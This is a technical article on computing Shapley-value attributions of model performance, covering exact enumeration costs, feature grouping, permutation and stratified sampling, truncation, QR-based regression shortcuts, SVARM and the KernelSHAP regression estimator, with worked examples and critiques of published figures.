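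Each feature's Shapley value is the sum, down its column, of each weight times the R² in that row. In every row but the first and last, the weights sum to zero, so an error in one of those subset values moves credit between features without changing the total. Small and large subsets have much larger weights than mid-sized ones. With ten features, $v(\{j\})$ has a weight of 1/10 in feature $j$'s value, while a five-feature subset containing $j$ has a weight of 1/1,260. If the subset values are noisy, extra refits or background rows therefore help most for the smallest and largest subsets.

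### A negative value, and what "exact" means

Feature 3's value is negative because of the −0.43 in its own row. A least-squares regression can't have a negative R² of this kind on its training data, because setting its coefficients to zero would match the baseline. On new data, it can do worse than predicting zero.

The R² of −0.43 for feature 3 alone is suspicious, however. Given the coefficients and correlations Bell and colleagues used to generate the data, this feature explains about 19% of the outcome's variance in the population, because it is correlated with the other two features. So low an R² would be very unlikely, even with only 50 training rows and 50 test rows. The population correlation between feature 3 and the outcome is also −0.43, so the entry may be a correlation put in the table by mistake. With 0.19 in its place, the Shapley values would be 0.49, 0.37 and 0.06, all positive.

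Enumeration is "exact" with either number only in the sense that it has no sampling error, the error that comes from skipping some subsets. The two-feature R² simulation by Hué and colleagues has only four subsets, so there is no need to skip any. But the second feature's contribution still came out 0.03 above the 0.905 implied by its fitted coefficient and the true covariance, almost entirely because the test set had only 1,000 rows.

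### Counting subsets, not marginal contributions

Hué and colleagues write that calculating the values of all $q$ features requires evaluating $q\cdot 2^{q-1}$ coalitions (subsets), which is 5,120 for ten features and 10,485,760 for twenty. This is actually the number of marginal contributions, since each feature can join $2^{q-1}$ subsets of the others. Each marginal contribution uses two subset values, and each subset value is used in $q$ marginal contributions, one for every feature that could join or leave the subset. Only $2\cdot q\,2^{q-1}/q=2^q$ subsets therefore need to be evaluated, so the published count is five times the correct number for ten features and ten times the correct number for twenty.

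A program that recomputes both subset values for every marginal contribution, instead of storing them, makes 10,240 evaluations for ten features, ten times as many as necessary. PlexusOne's documentation of a Shapley library for Go gives a complexity of this order for the exact method, because the method goes through the $2^{q-1}$ subsets separately for each feature. Counting orderings overstates the work even more, because the 3,628,800 orderings of ten features all pass through the same 1,024 subsets.

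The overcount also affected an experiment in which Hué and colleagues tested a sampling method, setting some of its budgets at 25% or 50% of $q\cdot 2^{q-1}$. With 15 features, the 50% budget is 122,880 draws, but only 32,768 distinct subsets exist, so most of the draws must have been repeats. The calculation took more than 100 minutes. Evaluating every subset once would have taken about a quarter as many evaluations and left no sampling error. Even the fixed budget they recommend, $2{,}048+2q$ draws, exceeds the number of subsets for models with up to 11 features.

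### How many features are too many

With ten features and 2,000 test rows, XPER's full double average requires about 4.1 billion predictions, which take 68 minutes at a million predictions per second. Using 100 background rows instead of 2,000 reduces the time to under four minutes.

Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets to evaluate. If evaluating one subset takes $c$ seconds and $T$ seconds are available, the largest feasible number of features is $\log_2(T/c)$, rounded down. The table applies this rule to some illustrative speeds on a single machine.

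| How each subset is scored | Time per subset | Most features in an hour | Most features in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares refit on compressed data | 0.0001 s | 25 | 29 |
| Fast model, 2,000 test rows × 100 background rows | 0.2 s | 14 | 18 |
| Fast model, 2,000 × 2,000 rows | 4 s | 9 | 14 |
| Refit that takes a minute | 60 s | 5 | 10 |
| Large model with 1,000 predictions per second, 2,000 × 100 rows | 200 s | 4 | 8 |

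The first row relies on a shortcut that Bell and colleagues describe. One matrix factorisation compresses the training data to as many rows as there are features, and another does the same for the test data. The computation needed to fit and score a regression then no longer depends on the original number of rows.

Many machines can evaluate the subsets in parallel, because no subset's value depends on another's. But each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so a thousand machines can handle only about ten more features than one machine can in the same time.

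Avoiding duplicate predictions saves a smaller amount of computation. Suppose a test row and a background row agree on three of ten features. Swapping those three values changes nothing, so the pair produces only 128 different composite rows instead of 1,024. *Exact explainer*, in the documentation of the Python package SHAP, describes a related technique. The program goes through the subsets in *Gray code* order, in which each subset differs from the previous one by a single feature. Fewer inputs then change between steps, which can reduce the number of model calls.

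### Published limits and software defaults

Hué and colleagues suggest enumeration typically for at most ten features. Bell and colleagues also call it impractical above about ten, although according to the table's first row, their compressed regressions would take only a tenth of a second for all 1,024 subsets of ten features. An online textbook chapter, *XPER*, puts the limit at about 15. These limits are hard to interpret without knowing how long one subset takes to evaluate.

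The Python package XPER evaluates every subset only if the user sets `kernel=False`, even when there are few features. By default, it uses a *kernel regression estimator*, which fits a weighted regression to a sample of subset values. Its documentation recommends this default for more than ten features. The documentation's example has five features, and so only 32 subsets, but still shows the sampling option first.

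Several better-known packages also offer enumeration, but they attribute single predictions rather than performance. Scoring a subset takes $B$ model evaluations for one prediction and 2,000 times as many for a test set of 2,000 rows. That increases the computation about as much as adding 11 features would. The packages' feature limits therefore suit performance attribution only if the model is very fast or the test set is small.

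- SHAP recommends its exact explainer for fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background data. Its separate kernel explainer enumerates when there are few features and samples when there are many.
- *permshap*, a function in R, enumerates by default for up to eight features. Above that, it samples until the results are precise enough and reports standard errors. Its documentation describes the enumerated values as "exact with respect to the selected background data", a qualification that applies equally to XPER and SAGE.
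- shapr, another R package, used all 16 subsets in an example with four features and no limit set by the user. According to shapr's *general usage* guide, the default has no upper bound on the number of subsets, but whether the package estimates the values iteratively, stopping once they are precise enough, depends on the number of features.

### Grouping features

Another way to make enumeration feasible is to treat several features as one. Each subset then contains either all of a group's features or none of them, and $q$ becomes the number of groups. Putting the ten loan features into five groups would reduce the number of subsets from 1,024 to 32. With all 2,232 test rows as background, XPER would need about 150 million predictions instead of 5.1 billion.

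Some features form natural groups, such as the yes-or-no columns, one per occupation, that represent a borrower's occupation. Replacing these columns separately can create a borrower with two occupations or none, and grouping them prevents this. Grouping strongly correlated features has a similar benefit when the left-out values come from marginal draws, because the group's values then come from the same background row and fit together.

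Grouping features changes the quantity being calculated, and it can change the values of features outside the group. If features 2 and 3 of the regression example form a group, the calculation uses only four of the eight subset values: 0 for no features, 0.81 for feature 1, 0.69 for the group and 0.92 for all three features. Feature 1 raises R² by 0.81 when it comes first and by 0.23 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.52. The group gets 0.40. Without grouping, feature 1 gets 0.59 and the other two get a total of 0.33.

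The whole difference comes from a three-way interaction, the part of the subset value that appears only when all three features are present, which is −0.44 in this example. The ordinary Shapley value divides it equally among the three features, so feature 1 gets a third. When features 2 and 3 are grouped, feature 1 and the group each get half. An interaction between only two features causes no such difference. If one is in the group and the other isn't, each side gets half with or without grouping, and if both are in the group, the group gets all of it. Adding up separate values after the calculation is therefore not the same as grouping features beforehand. For example, Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation describes an option that sums the values of a categorical variable's columns to get one value for the variable. The sum makes the output easier to read, but it isn't the same quantity as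 the value from grouping the columns beforehand.

Grouping also hides how much each member of the group contributes. The *Owen value* divides the group's share among its members by averaging only over orderings that keep each group's members next to each other. In the regression example, this leaves out the two orderings that place feature 1 between features 2 and 3. The averages over the other four are 0.52 for feature 1, 0.505 for feature 2 and −0.105 for feature 3, so the last two add up to the group's 0.40.

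SHAP can apply this idea repeatedly, using a hierarchical clustering of the features. If the hierarchy is balanced, the number of feature patterns to evaluate grows as $q^2$ instead of $2^q$, and SHAP's recommended limit for the method is about 100 features. The results also depend on the clustering, so two analysts who cluster the same features differently can get different values even if both compute them exactly.

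## Many features: sampling orderings

A model with 50 features has about $10^{15}$ subsets, far too many to evaluate. But the Shapley value is an average over orderings, and one can estimate an average from a random sample. *Permutation sampling* works as follows:

1. Compute $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\text{all})$ once.
2. Shuffle the features into a random order, with every order equally likely.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, computing the subset value after each addition.
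4. Record each feature's *gain*, its marginal contribution on arrival.
5. Repeat for $R$ orders and average each feature's gains.

Every order starts at the empty set and ends at the full set, so each adds at most $q-1$ new subsets, and $R$ orders take $R(q-1)+2$ subset values. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that each value serves as the end of one gain and the start of the next, which halves the work compared with computing every gain separately. With 20 features, 1,000 orders take 19,002 subset values, while enumeration takes 1,048,576. With ten features, 114 orders take more evaluations than enumeration, unless the program stores and reuses repeated values.

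For a fixed $v$, the estimate is unbiased no matter how few orders are sampled, because a feature's expected gain in a random order is its average gain over all $q!$ orders, which is its Shapley value.

The gains in each order also sum exactly to $v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset)$, because every intermediate subset value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The estimates therefore add up correctly even after a single order, so a correct total is not evidence that they are accurate. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove a more general version in *Shapley Values*. If $v$ is a sum of parts that share no features, a single order gives each part's total exactly, and sampling errors affect only the division within each part. This applies, for example, to the population R² of a linear regression whose features form groups that are uncorrelated with each other.

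### How many orders

Let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of feature $j$'s gain from one random order to the next. For $R$ independent orders, the variances add up and the average divides their sum by $R^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j)=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{R},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sqrt R}.$$

In practice, one replaces $\sigma_j$ with the standard deviation of the recorded gains.

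In the three-feature regression of Bell and colleagues, feature 1's gains over the six possible orders are 0.81, 0.81, 0.23, 0.23, 1.25 and 0.23. Their mean is 0.593 and their variance is 0.154, so a standard error of 0.01 requires sampling $0.154/0.01^2$, or about 1,535 orders. A standard error of 0.005 requires over 6,000. More than half of this variance comes from the suspicious R² of −0.43 for feature 3 alone. Replacing that value with 0.19 reduces the variance to 0.071, and about 710 orders are then enough for a standard error of 0.01.

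Sampling errors for different features are not independent, because they must sum to zero. In the example, an order that puts feature 1 ahead of feature 2 usually raises feature 1's gain and lowers feature 2's. The difference between their gains has a variance of 0.573, whereas independent errors would give 0.307. To judge which of two features matters more, it is therefore better to compute the difference in each sampled order and take the standard error of those differences. Combining the two separate standard errors as if the errors were independent would make the ranking look more certain than it is.

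The number of features has less effect on accuracy than one might expect. Suppose that adding a feature never lowers the score, and let $V=v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset)$. The gains in any order are then non-negative and sum to $V$, so their squares sum to at most $V^2$. It follows that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{q}\mathrm{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_j-\phi_j)^2\bigr]\le\frac{V^2}{R},$$

whatever the value of $q$. For a model with an AUC 0.25 above the baseline, 1,000 orders keep the root of the expected total squared error below 0.008, with 20 features or with 500. The number of subset values needed for a given total error thus grows only in proportion to $q$. Scores on test data can fall when a feature is added, which weakens the guarantee, and spreading $V$ over more features makes each attribution smaller relative to the error.

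### From the Electoral College to model performance

In *Values of Large Games, IV* (RAND, 1960), Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random sampling to estimate the power of each state in the US Electoral College. In a voting game, a state's gain is 1 if its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is the probability that it casts the deciding votes when the states join in random order. In *Values of Large Games, VI* (1962), they calculated the values for all 51 players exactly and confirmed the earlier finding that the system favours the larger states.

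Castro, Gómez and Tejada developed sampling into a general method for cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). The calculation is polynomial because the number of subset values needed per order grows in proportion to the number of players instead of doubling with each added player.

Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, applied this algorithm to a performance metric. They valued each subset by how much it reduced a linear classifier's training loss compared with using no features, and they refit the classifier only for subsets that appeared in a sampled order. For datasets with fewer than ten features, they compared the estimates with the exact Shapley values. The errors were between 0.5% and 10% with 100 samples and at most 4% with 1,000. This is about the improvement expected in theory,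 since ten times as many samples should divide the error by 3.2. They considered 100 samples enough for selecting the features whose Shapley value exceeds an equal share of the no-feature loss. Larger samples did not change which features were selected.

Moehle, Boyd and Ang sampled orders in 2022 to divide the performance of an investment portfolio, and Borup and colleagues used the same approach to divide the out-of-sample loss of economic forecasting models among their predictors. Forecasters often want several metrics, or separate results for booms and recessions. With refitting or SAGE, they can store the predictions for every subset along the sampled orders and compute all of these results later without running the model again.

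### Guarantees and their price

A standard error leads to a confidence interval through the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent gains is approximately normal. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that the theorem is exact only in the limit of infinitely many orders. Castro, Gómez and Tejada relied on it, and with a finite number of orders the interval has an error of unknown size. Maleki and colleagues offer two guarantees that hold for any number of orders. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

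$$R\ge\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(Chebyshev)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R\ge\frac{r_j^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(Hoeffding)},$$

where $r_j$ is the difference between the feature's largest and smallest possible gains.

The table compares these numbers with the normal approximation at 95% probability. The first case is feature 1 of the regression example, with a range of 1.02. The second is a hypothetical feature whose gains in AUC have a standard deviation of 0.05. AUC lies between 0 and 1, so without further information a gain could be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2.

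| Basis | Orders for feature 1, error below 0.02 | Orders for the AUC feature, error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1,475 | 97 |
| Chebyshev | 7,677 | 500 |
| Hoeffding | 4,798 | 73,778 |

Chebyshev's inequality requires about five times as many orders as the normal approximation in both cases. The number for Hoeffding's inequality depends on how much is known about the range, and for the AUC feature it is 760 times the normal approximation's. Chebyshev's also requires the true variance, and estimating it from the sample brings back the uncertainty that the guarantee was supposed to remove. Both inequalities cover only one feature at a time. One set of orders can serve all the features, as Maleki and colleagues note, but the simplest way to get all ten features of a model within $\varepsilon$ at once is to divide $\delta$ by ten, which raises Hoeffding's number by 62%.

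The normal approximation has worked well in tests. Mayer and Wüthrich simulated games with four and ten players, evaluating each ordering together with its reverse. The standard errors from the central limit theorem were very close to the actual spread of the estimates over 1,000 repetitions, even in the smallest samples, which had 256 pairs.

The approximation is less trustworthy when a feature has a rare, extreme gain. Suppose a feature does badly on its own, as feature 3 appears to, but hardly matters once another feature is present. With 50 features, it comes first in only one order in 50, so there is a 36% chance that it never comes first in a sample of 50 orders. In that case, neither the estimate nor its standard error reflects the extreme gain.

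### Balancing the positions

One can rule out such gaps by sampling each position separately, a form of *stratified sampling*. Let $\phi_{j,k}$ be feature $j$'s average gain when it joins $k$ other features, and $\sigma_{j,k}^2$ the variance of its gains at that size. Each size has the same total weight, so $\phi_j$ is the plain average of $\phi_{j,0},\dots,\phi_{j,q-1}$. The variance of a gain in a random order splits into two parts:

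$$\sigma_j^2=\frac1q\sum_{k=0}^{q-1}\sigma_{j,k}^2+\frac1q\sum_{k=0}^{q-1}(\phi_{j,k}-\phi_j)^2.$$

Taking the same number of draws at every position removes the variance between the positions' average gains. In the regression example, feature 1 always adds 0.81 when it comes first and 0.23 when it comes last. In the middle, it adds 0.23 or 1.25, depending on which feature came before it. Equal numbers of draws reduce the variance per draw from 0.154 to 0.087.

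Taking more draws where the gains vary more is better still. The *Neyman allocation* makes the number of draws proportional to $\sigma_{j,k}$, which reduces the variance per draw to the square of the average $\sigma_{j,k}$. For feature 1 this is 0.029, less than a fifth of the original variance, because nearly all the draws go to the middle position. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that stratified sampling with the best allocation never has a higher variance than permutation sampling with the same number of gains. In the tests in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro, Gómez and colleagues, 2017), stratification brought improvements of about 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case.

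These comparisons can make stratified sampling look better than it is, because its draws require more subset values. A separately drawn gain takes two subset values and helps estimate only one feature's attribution, so one gain for each of $q$ features takes about $2q$ values, compared with $q-1$ for an order. Stratification therefore has to cut the variance by more than half to be more accurate for the same number of subset values. If Castro and colleagues measured their average reduction of 30% with equal numbers of gains, it is too small. The estimates also no longer add up exactly to the total, since each feature has its own sample.

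Stratified sampling also needs at least $2q^2$ draws, or 22,898 for 107 features, so Mitchell and colleagues left it out of their tests on datasets with 90 and 107 features. In their tests on smaller datasets, it did worse than random orders evaluated together with their reverses, although they counted gains rather than subset values.

The Neyman allocation also requires variances that are unknown in advance. Maleki and colleagues instead assume that a subset's value lies between two multiples of its size. The possible range of the gains then grows with subset size, and the best allocation takes draws in proportion to $(k+1)^{2/3}$, so most draws go to large subsets. This allocation is poorly suited to predictive performance, because a feature added to many others often explains little that they don't already explain.

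In *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases*, Alizad and Milani (2025) estimate the variances as they sample. They allocate the first round of draws without regard to variance, then direct later rounds to the groups of subsets where the gains have varied most. In their tests, which attribute database query results to individual records, this reduced the error more than stratification alone did. A group whose first few gains happen to be similar can get too few draws afterwards, so it is wise to set a minimum number of draws for every group.

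A simpler way to balance the positions is to draw a random order and rotate it, moving the first feature to the end each time, until every feature has been in every position once. The $q$ rotations take as many subset values as $q$ separate orders. Each rotation is itself a complete, uniformly random order, so the gains still sum to the total. For feature 1, this gives the same variance of 0.087 per order as equal stratification, without the extra subset values. In other cases, the variance also depends on how the gains from different rotations are correlated.

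### Spreading the orders out

Independent random orderings can resemble each other by chance, which wastes evaluations. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods choose samples that cover the possibilities more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues adapted several of these methods to sample orderings.

*Kernel herding* measures the similarity of two orders by how many pairs of features they rank the same way. For each new order, it draws 25 random candidates and keeps the one least similar to the earlier orders. Under certain conditions, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/R$ instead of $1/\sqrt R$. *Sequential Bayesian quadrature* also picks orders one by one but gives them unequal weights in the average.

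Other methods use geometry. Sorting the coordinates of a random direction in $q$-dimensional space gives a random order, and the opposite direction gives the reverse order. The *orthogonal* method draws random directions at right angles to each other and adds their opposites, which gives batches of $2(q-1)$ very different orders. The *Sobol* method converts a standard sequence of evenly spread points into orders.

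The main test used boosted trees on six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features, where exact Shapley values were available for comparison. The baseline sampled random orderings and paired each with its reverse.

| Method | Accuracy compared with the baseline | Time to pick 1,000 orders of 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel herding | Good with 8 and 10 features, worse with 90 and 107 | 85 s |
| Sequential Bayesian quadrature | As herding, but more accurate where both do well | Too slow to test |
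| Orthogonal | Similar with few orders, better with more, on all six datasets | 0.4 s |
| Sobol | Worse on four of the six datasets | 1 s |

The ranking changed for image classification. Mitchell and colleagues divided each of eight images into 256 tiles and treated the tiles as features. The Sobol method had the lowest estimated error on every image. No method was best everywhere, but the orthogonal one was the safest choice for tabular data. On one dataset, the methods differed less for a small neural network than for boosted trees, perhaps because weaker interactions in the network made the choice of orders matter less.

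All these tests involve attributing single predictions. For performance attribution, the time needed to pick the orders matters much less. A thousand orders of 50 features require 49,002 subset values, which take 2.7 hours to compute at 0.2 seconds each, so 85 seconds of herding would add less than 1%. Herding's poor accuracy with many features is the bigger problem.

Well-spread orders depend on each other, so the formula $\sigma_j^2/R$ no longer gives the variance of the estimate. One can instead draw several independent batches and estimate the variance from the spread of their averages. An orthogonal batch for 50 features contains 98 orders, so a sample of 1,000 orders has about ten batches.

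### Stopping an order early

If the first 15 of 50 features bring the score close to that of the full model, the other 35 can't change it much in total. *Truncation* stops adding features at that point and records a gain of zero for each remaining one. Ghorbani and Zou used it in 2019 to value training rows. It can save a lot of computation, especially with refitting, because the skipped models are the ones with the most features.

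Truncation introduces a bias that sampling more orders doesn't remove. Suppose we truncate the three-feature regression as soon as R² is within 0.12 of its final value of 0.92. Feature 1 alone reaches 0.81, so we stop right after it in any order that starts with it, and feature 2 loses the 0.10 or 0.11 it would have added. Averaged over all six orders, feature 2's value falls from 0.47 to 0.42. Feature 1 keeps its 0.59, and the total is 0.87 instead of 0.92. The bias mostly lowers the values of features that add a little to an already good model or duplicate information in stronger features.

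With a tolerance of $\tau$, the unrecorded gains in an order sum to at most $\tau$ in absolute value, so the total is off by at most $\tau$. The error for an individual feature can be larger. For example, if one skipped feature would have raised the score by 0.10 and the next would have lowered it by 0.10, the total is unaffected but both attributions are wrong. On test data, truncation can therefore hide features that make a good model worse.

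The stopping rule should compare the score with $v(\text{all})$, which is known from the start. Stopping when the score has not risen for a while is riskier. If two features are useful only in combination, adding the first does not raise the score, so this rule may end the ordering before the second is added.

One way to save evaluations without introducing bias is to continue the order past the stopping point with probability $p$, say 20%, and to multiply the remaining gains by $1/p$ when it continues. This increases the variance, and the attributions sum to the total only on average.

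### A whole order for the price of one regression

For least-squares regression, one can evaluate each order with much less computation. Fitting a regression on $N$ rows and $k$ features takes on the order of $Nk^2$ operations. An order requires one regression for each $k$ from 1 to $q$, or about $Nq^3$ operations, so $R$ orders require $O(RNq^3)$. Bell and colleagues reduce this in two steps, both of which use the *QR factorisation*, which writes a matrix as the product of a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular columns of length one and a matrix $T$ with zeros below the diagonal.

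The first step is the compression described earlier. If $X=QT$ is the table of training features and $y$ the outcomes, then

$$\|X\theta-y\|^2=\|T\theta-Q^{\top}y\|^2+\text{constant}$$

for any coefficients $\theta$. Regressions on the $q$ rows of $T$ therefore give the same coefficients as regressions on all $N$ rows, for every subset of features. This costs $O(Nq^2)$ once and reduces the cost of each order from $O(Nq^3)$ to $O(q^4)$.

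The second step computes all the regressions in an order together. It rearranges the columns of $T$ in the sampled order $\pi$ and factorises the result again, as $Q_\pi T_\pi$. Because $T_\pi$ has zeros below the diagonal, its first $k$ columns involve only its first $k$ rows. The coefficients for the first $k$ features therefore solve a triangular system formed by the top-left $k\times k$ block of $T_\pi$ and the first $k$ entries of $z$, where $z=Q_\pi^{\top}Q^{\top}y$. The same factorisation serves every $k$, so the whole order takes $O(q^3)$ operations, about as many as a single regression on the compressed data. If the metric is R² on the training data, the coefficients aren't needed, because the $k$-th feature raises R² by $z_k^2/\|y\|^2$. For R² on test data, Bell and colleagues apply the coefficients to a compressed version of the test set, which also takes $O(q^3)$ operations per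 order.

The whole computation thus takes $O(Nq^2+Rq^3)$ operations instead of $O(RNq^3)$. With 100 features and 100,000 rows each for training and testing, 8,192 orders took just over nine minutes on a laptop-class processor, or 67 milliseconds per order. The direct method took 33 seconds per order, about 500 times as long, and would have needed three days for the same sample. Based on operation counts alone, the saving would be even larger, but those counts leave out fixed overheads, which matter more when the regressions are small.

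A larger test had 1,000 features and a million rows each for training and testing. On four graphics processors, the compression took 27 seconds. Bell and colleagues then sampled orders until the estimated error, the distance between the estimated and true lists of 1,000 values, was below 0.001. This took 29,696 orders and under four minutes.

But the printed description of these data can't be right. It combines 100 useful features, each with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 2, with noise that has a variance of 1.5 million. The population R² would then be about 0.0003, and with so little R² to divide among the features, the estimates would have met the tolerance after the first batch of orders. The actual noise was presumably much weaker. Not knowing the noise level doesn't affect the time per order, but makes it hard to predict how many orders a similar problem would need.

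The shortcut also works for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, because the penalty is equivalent to $q$ extra rows of data. With other penalties, such as the lasso's, the compression still works but each subset needs its own fit. The compressed test set preserves only squared errors, so a metric such as the mean absolute error requires predictions for the original test rows.

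## Many features: sampling subsets

In a sampled ordering, each new subset value helps estimate only two attributions, whereas the enumeration formula uses every value for all $q$ of them. A sampling method can also use every value for all $q$ attributions if it draws the subsets independently instead of in nested chains.

To see how, compare subsets of the same size. Let $\bar v_s^{+j}$ be the average value of the subsets of size $s$ that contain feature $j$, and $\bar v_s^{-j}$ the average value of those that lack it. Grouping the terms of the enumeration formula by size gives

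$$\phi_j=\frac{V}{q}+\frac1q\sum_{s=1}^{q-1}\bigl(\bar v_s^{+j}-\bar v_s^{-j}\bigr),$$

where $V=v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset)$ as before. Each feature starts with an equal share of the total and then gains or loses according to how well subsets do with it and without it. In the three-feature regression of Bell and colleagues, feature 1 alone has an R² of 0.81, while the other two features average 0.13 on their own. The two pairs that contain feature 1 average 0.87, and the pair without it has 0.69. Its Shapley value is therefore $(0.92+0.68+0.18)/3=0.59$, as before. The formula contains no marginal contributions, so there is no need to evaluate pairs of subsets that differ by one feature.

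### Averaging the values directly

The simplest estimator draws a size from 1 to $q-1$, each equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. After $m$ such draws $S_1,\dots,S_m$, it computes

$$\hat\phi_j=\frac Vq+\frac{q-1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_j(S_i)\,v(S_i),\qquad c_j(S)=\begin{cases}1/s & \text{if } j\in S\\ -1/(q-s) & \text{if } j\notin S.\end{cases}$$

This is unbiased because a fraction $s/q$ of the subsets of size $s$ contain $j$, and multiplying by $1/s$ gives them a total weight of $1/q$. The subsets without $j$ get a total weight of $-1/q$ in the same way. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia named the idea *maximum sample reuse* in 2023. They used it for the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights every subset equally.

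Reuse has a drawback that orderings don't have. A constant added to every subset value cancels from every marginal contribution, but in the direct average it cancels only in expectation. If feature $j$ happens to be in more of the sampled subsets than it should be, it gets credit for part of the constant. A constant $a$ on its own contributes a variance of

$$\frac{a^2}{m}\cdot\frac{2(q-1)}{q}\,H,\qquad H=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{q-1}.$$

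With 20 features, $H$ is 3.55, and SHAP's default rule, $2q+2{,}048$, gives 2,088 draws. With that many draws, each attribution has a standard error of 0.028 even if no feature is useful and every subset has an AUC of 0.5. If the metric is a total log-likelihood of about −1,000, the standard error is about 57, which could easily exceed the features' total contribution.

*Centring*, or subtracting a suitable number from every value before averaging, removes much of this error. Suppose each of 20 features adds exactly 0.0125 to the AUC, whichever others are present, so the full model reaches 0.75. The standard errors with 2,088 draws are as follows.

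| Subtracted from each subset value | Standard error of each attribution (true value 0.0125) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 |
| 0.5, the baseline | 0.0086 |
| 0.625, midway between the baseline and the full score | 0.0048 |
| $0.5+0.0125s$, a line through both | 0 |

Subtracting a number that depends on the subset's size introduces no bias as long as the number is fixed in advance or estimated from other draws, because the weights $c_j$ average to zero within each size. The line in the last row requires only $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\text{all})$.

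### Separate averages for each size

Dividing by actual counts instead of expected ones also removes the constant. The estimate is then the average sampled value of the subsets that contain $j$ minus the average for those that don't, so any constant cancels exactly. Patrick Kolpaczki and colleagues built a method on this in 2024, called SVARM ("Shapley value approximation without requesting marginals"). Its basic version uses two sets of draws. The probabilities in one set give the Shapley weights to the subsets with $j$, and those in the other give them to the subsets without $j$.

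In the basic version, an average that happens to include too many large subsets is too high, because large subsets usually perform better than small ones. *Stratified SVARM* therefore keeps a separate pair of averages for each feature and subset size, and combines them at the end. Each sampled subset of size $s$ updates the "with" average for each of its $s$ members and the "without" average for each of the other $q-s$ features. The method also evaluates all subsets of sizes 1 and $q-1$, which takes only 40 evaluations with 20 features.

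If the values of subsets of size $s$ have variance $\tau_s^2$ among themselves and $m_s$ of the draws have that size, the variance of the stratified estimate is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j)\approx\sum_{s=1}^{q-1}\frac{\tau_s^2}{m_s\,s(q-s)}.$$

Score differences between subset sizes no longer add error, so the estimate is exact in the example with 20 equal features, but score differences among subsets of the same size still add error. Suppose instead that one feature accounts for the whole 0.25 of AUC and the other 19 never change the score. With 2,088 draws spread evenly over the sizes, the estimate for each useless feature has a standard error of about 0.005, because the subsets that contain it may by chance include the useful feature more or less often than the subsets that lack it. Permutation sampling gives the useless features exactly zero after a single order.

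Direct averages handle noisy subset values better because they use every value to estimate every feature's attribution, whereas permutation sampling gets only one gain per feature from a whole order. If every refit adds an independent random error of the same size to its subset's score, then for the same number of subset values, the variance due to these errors is $(q-1)/H$ times as large with permutation sampling as with direct averages, or 5.4 times with 20 features. Direct averages are therefore the better choice when the differences between subsets come mainly from noise and complicated interactions, and permutation sampling is better when they come mainly from features that each add a steady amount.

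### A regression that returns the Shapley values

The *kernel regression estimator* reuses every value for every feature and is also exact when each feature adds a steady amount. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017 as KernelSHAP. It treats a subset's value as the baseline plus one number for each feature present, and chooses the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{S:\,0<s<q}w_s\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j=1}^q\phi_j=V,$$

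with the weight

$$w_s=\frac{q-1}{\binom qs\,s\,(q-s)}$$

for each subset of size $s$. If the sum covers all the subsets, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, however badly a sum of separate contributions fits the subset values.

The proof is short. Let $e(S)$ be the expression in the large brackets, the part of the value that the sum fails to explain. Because the numbers have a fixed total, raising one means lowering others. At the minimum no such exchange can help, so $\sum_{S\ni j}w_s\,e(S)$ must be the same for every feature. It then equals its average over the features, which gives

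$$\sum_S w_s\Bigl(\mathbf 1[j\in S]-\frac sq\Bigr)e(S)=0,$$

where $\mathbf 1[j\in S]$ is 1 if $S$ contains $j$ and 0 otherwise. For subsets of size $s$, the left side is $w_s\binom qs\,s(q-s)/q^2$ times the difference between the average of $e$ with $j$ and without it. The weight $w_s$ cancels the number of subsets and the factor $s(q-s)$, so every size counts equally, as the Shapley value requires. The fitted sum has the same with-and-without difference at every size, $(q\phi_j-V)/(q-1)$. Adding up the $q-1$ sizes gives

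$$\sum_{s=1}^{q-1}\bigl(\bar v_s^{+j}-\bar v_s^{-j}\bigr)=q\phi_j-V,$$

which is the same-size formula from the start of this section.

The full regression saves nothing, since it needs almost all $2^q$ values. The saving comes from fitting it to a sample:

1. Compute $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\text{all})$.
2. Draw $m$ subsets, with probability $p(S)$ for each subset $S$, and compute their values.
3. Give each draw the weight $w_s/p(S)$. If the probabilities are proportional to $w_s$, all draws have equal weight.
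4. Build in the constraint by replacing $\phi_q$ with $V$ minus the other numbers. With $z_{ij}=1$ if draw $i$ contains feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, the outcome for draw $i$ becomes $y_i=v(S_i)-v(\emptyset)-z_{iq}V$ and the predictors become $x_{ij}=z_{ij}-z_{iq}$.
5. Solve the weighted least-squares problem for the $q-1$ remaining numbers, and get $\phi_q$ from the total.

With 20 features, step 5 solves 19 equations in 19 unknowns, which takes almost no time.

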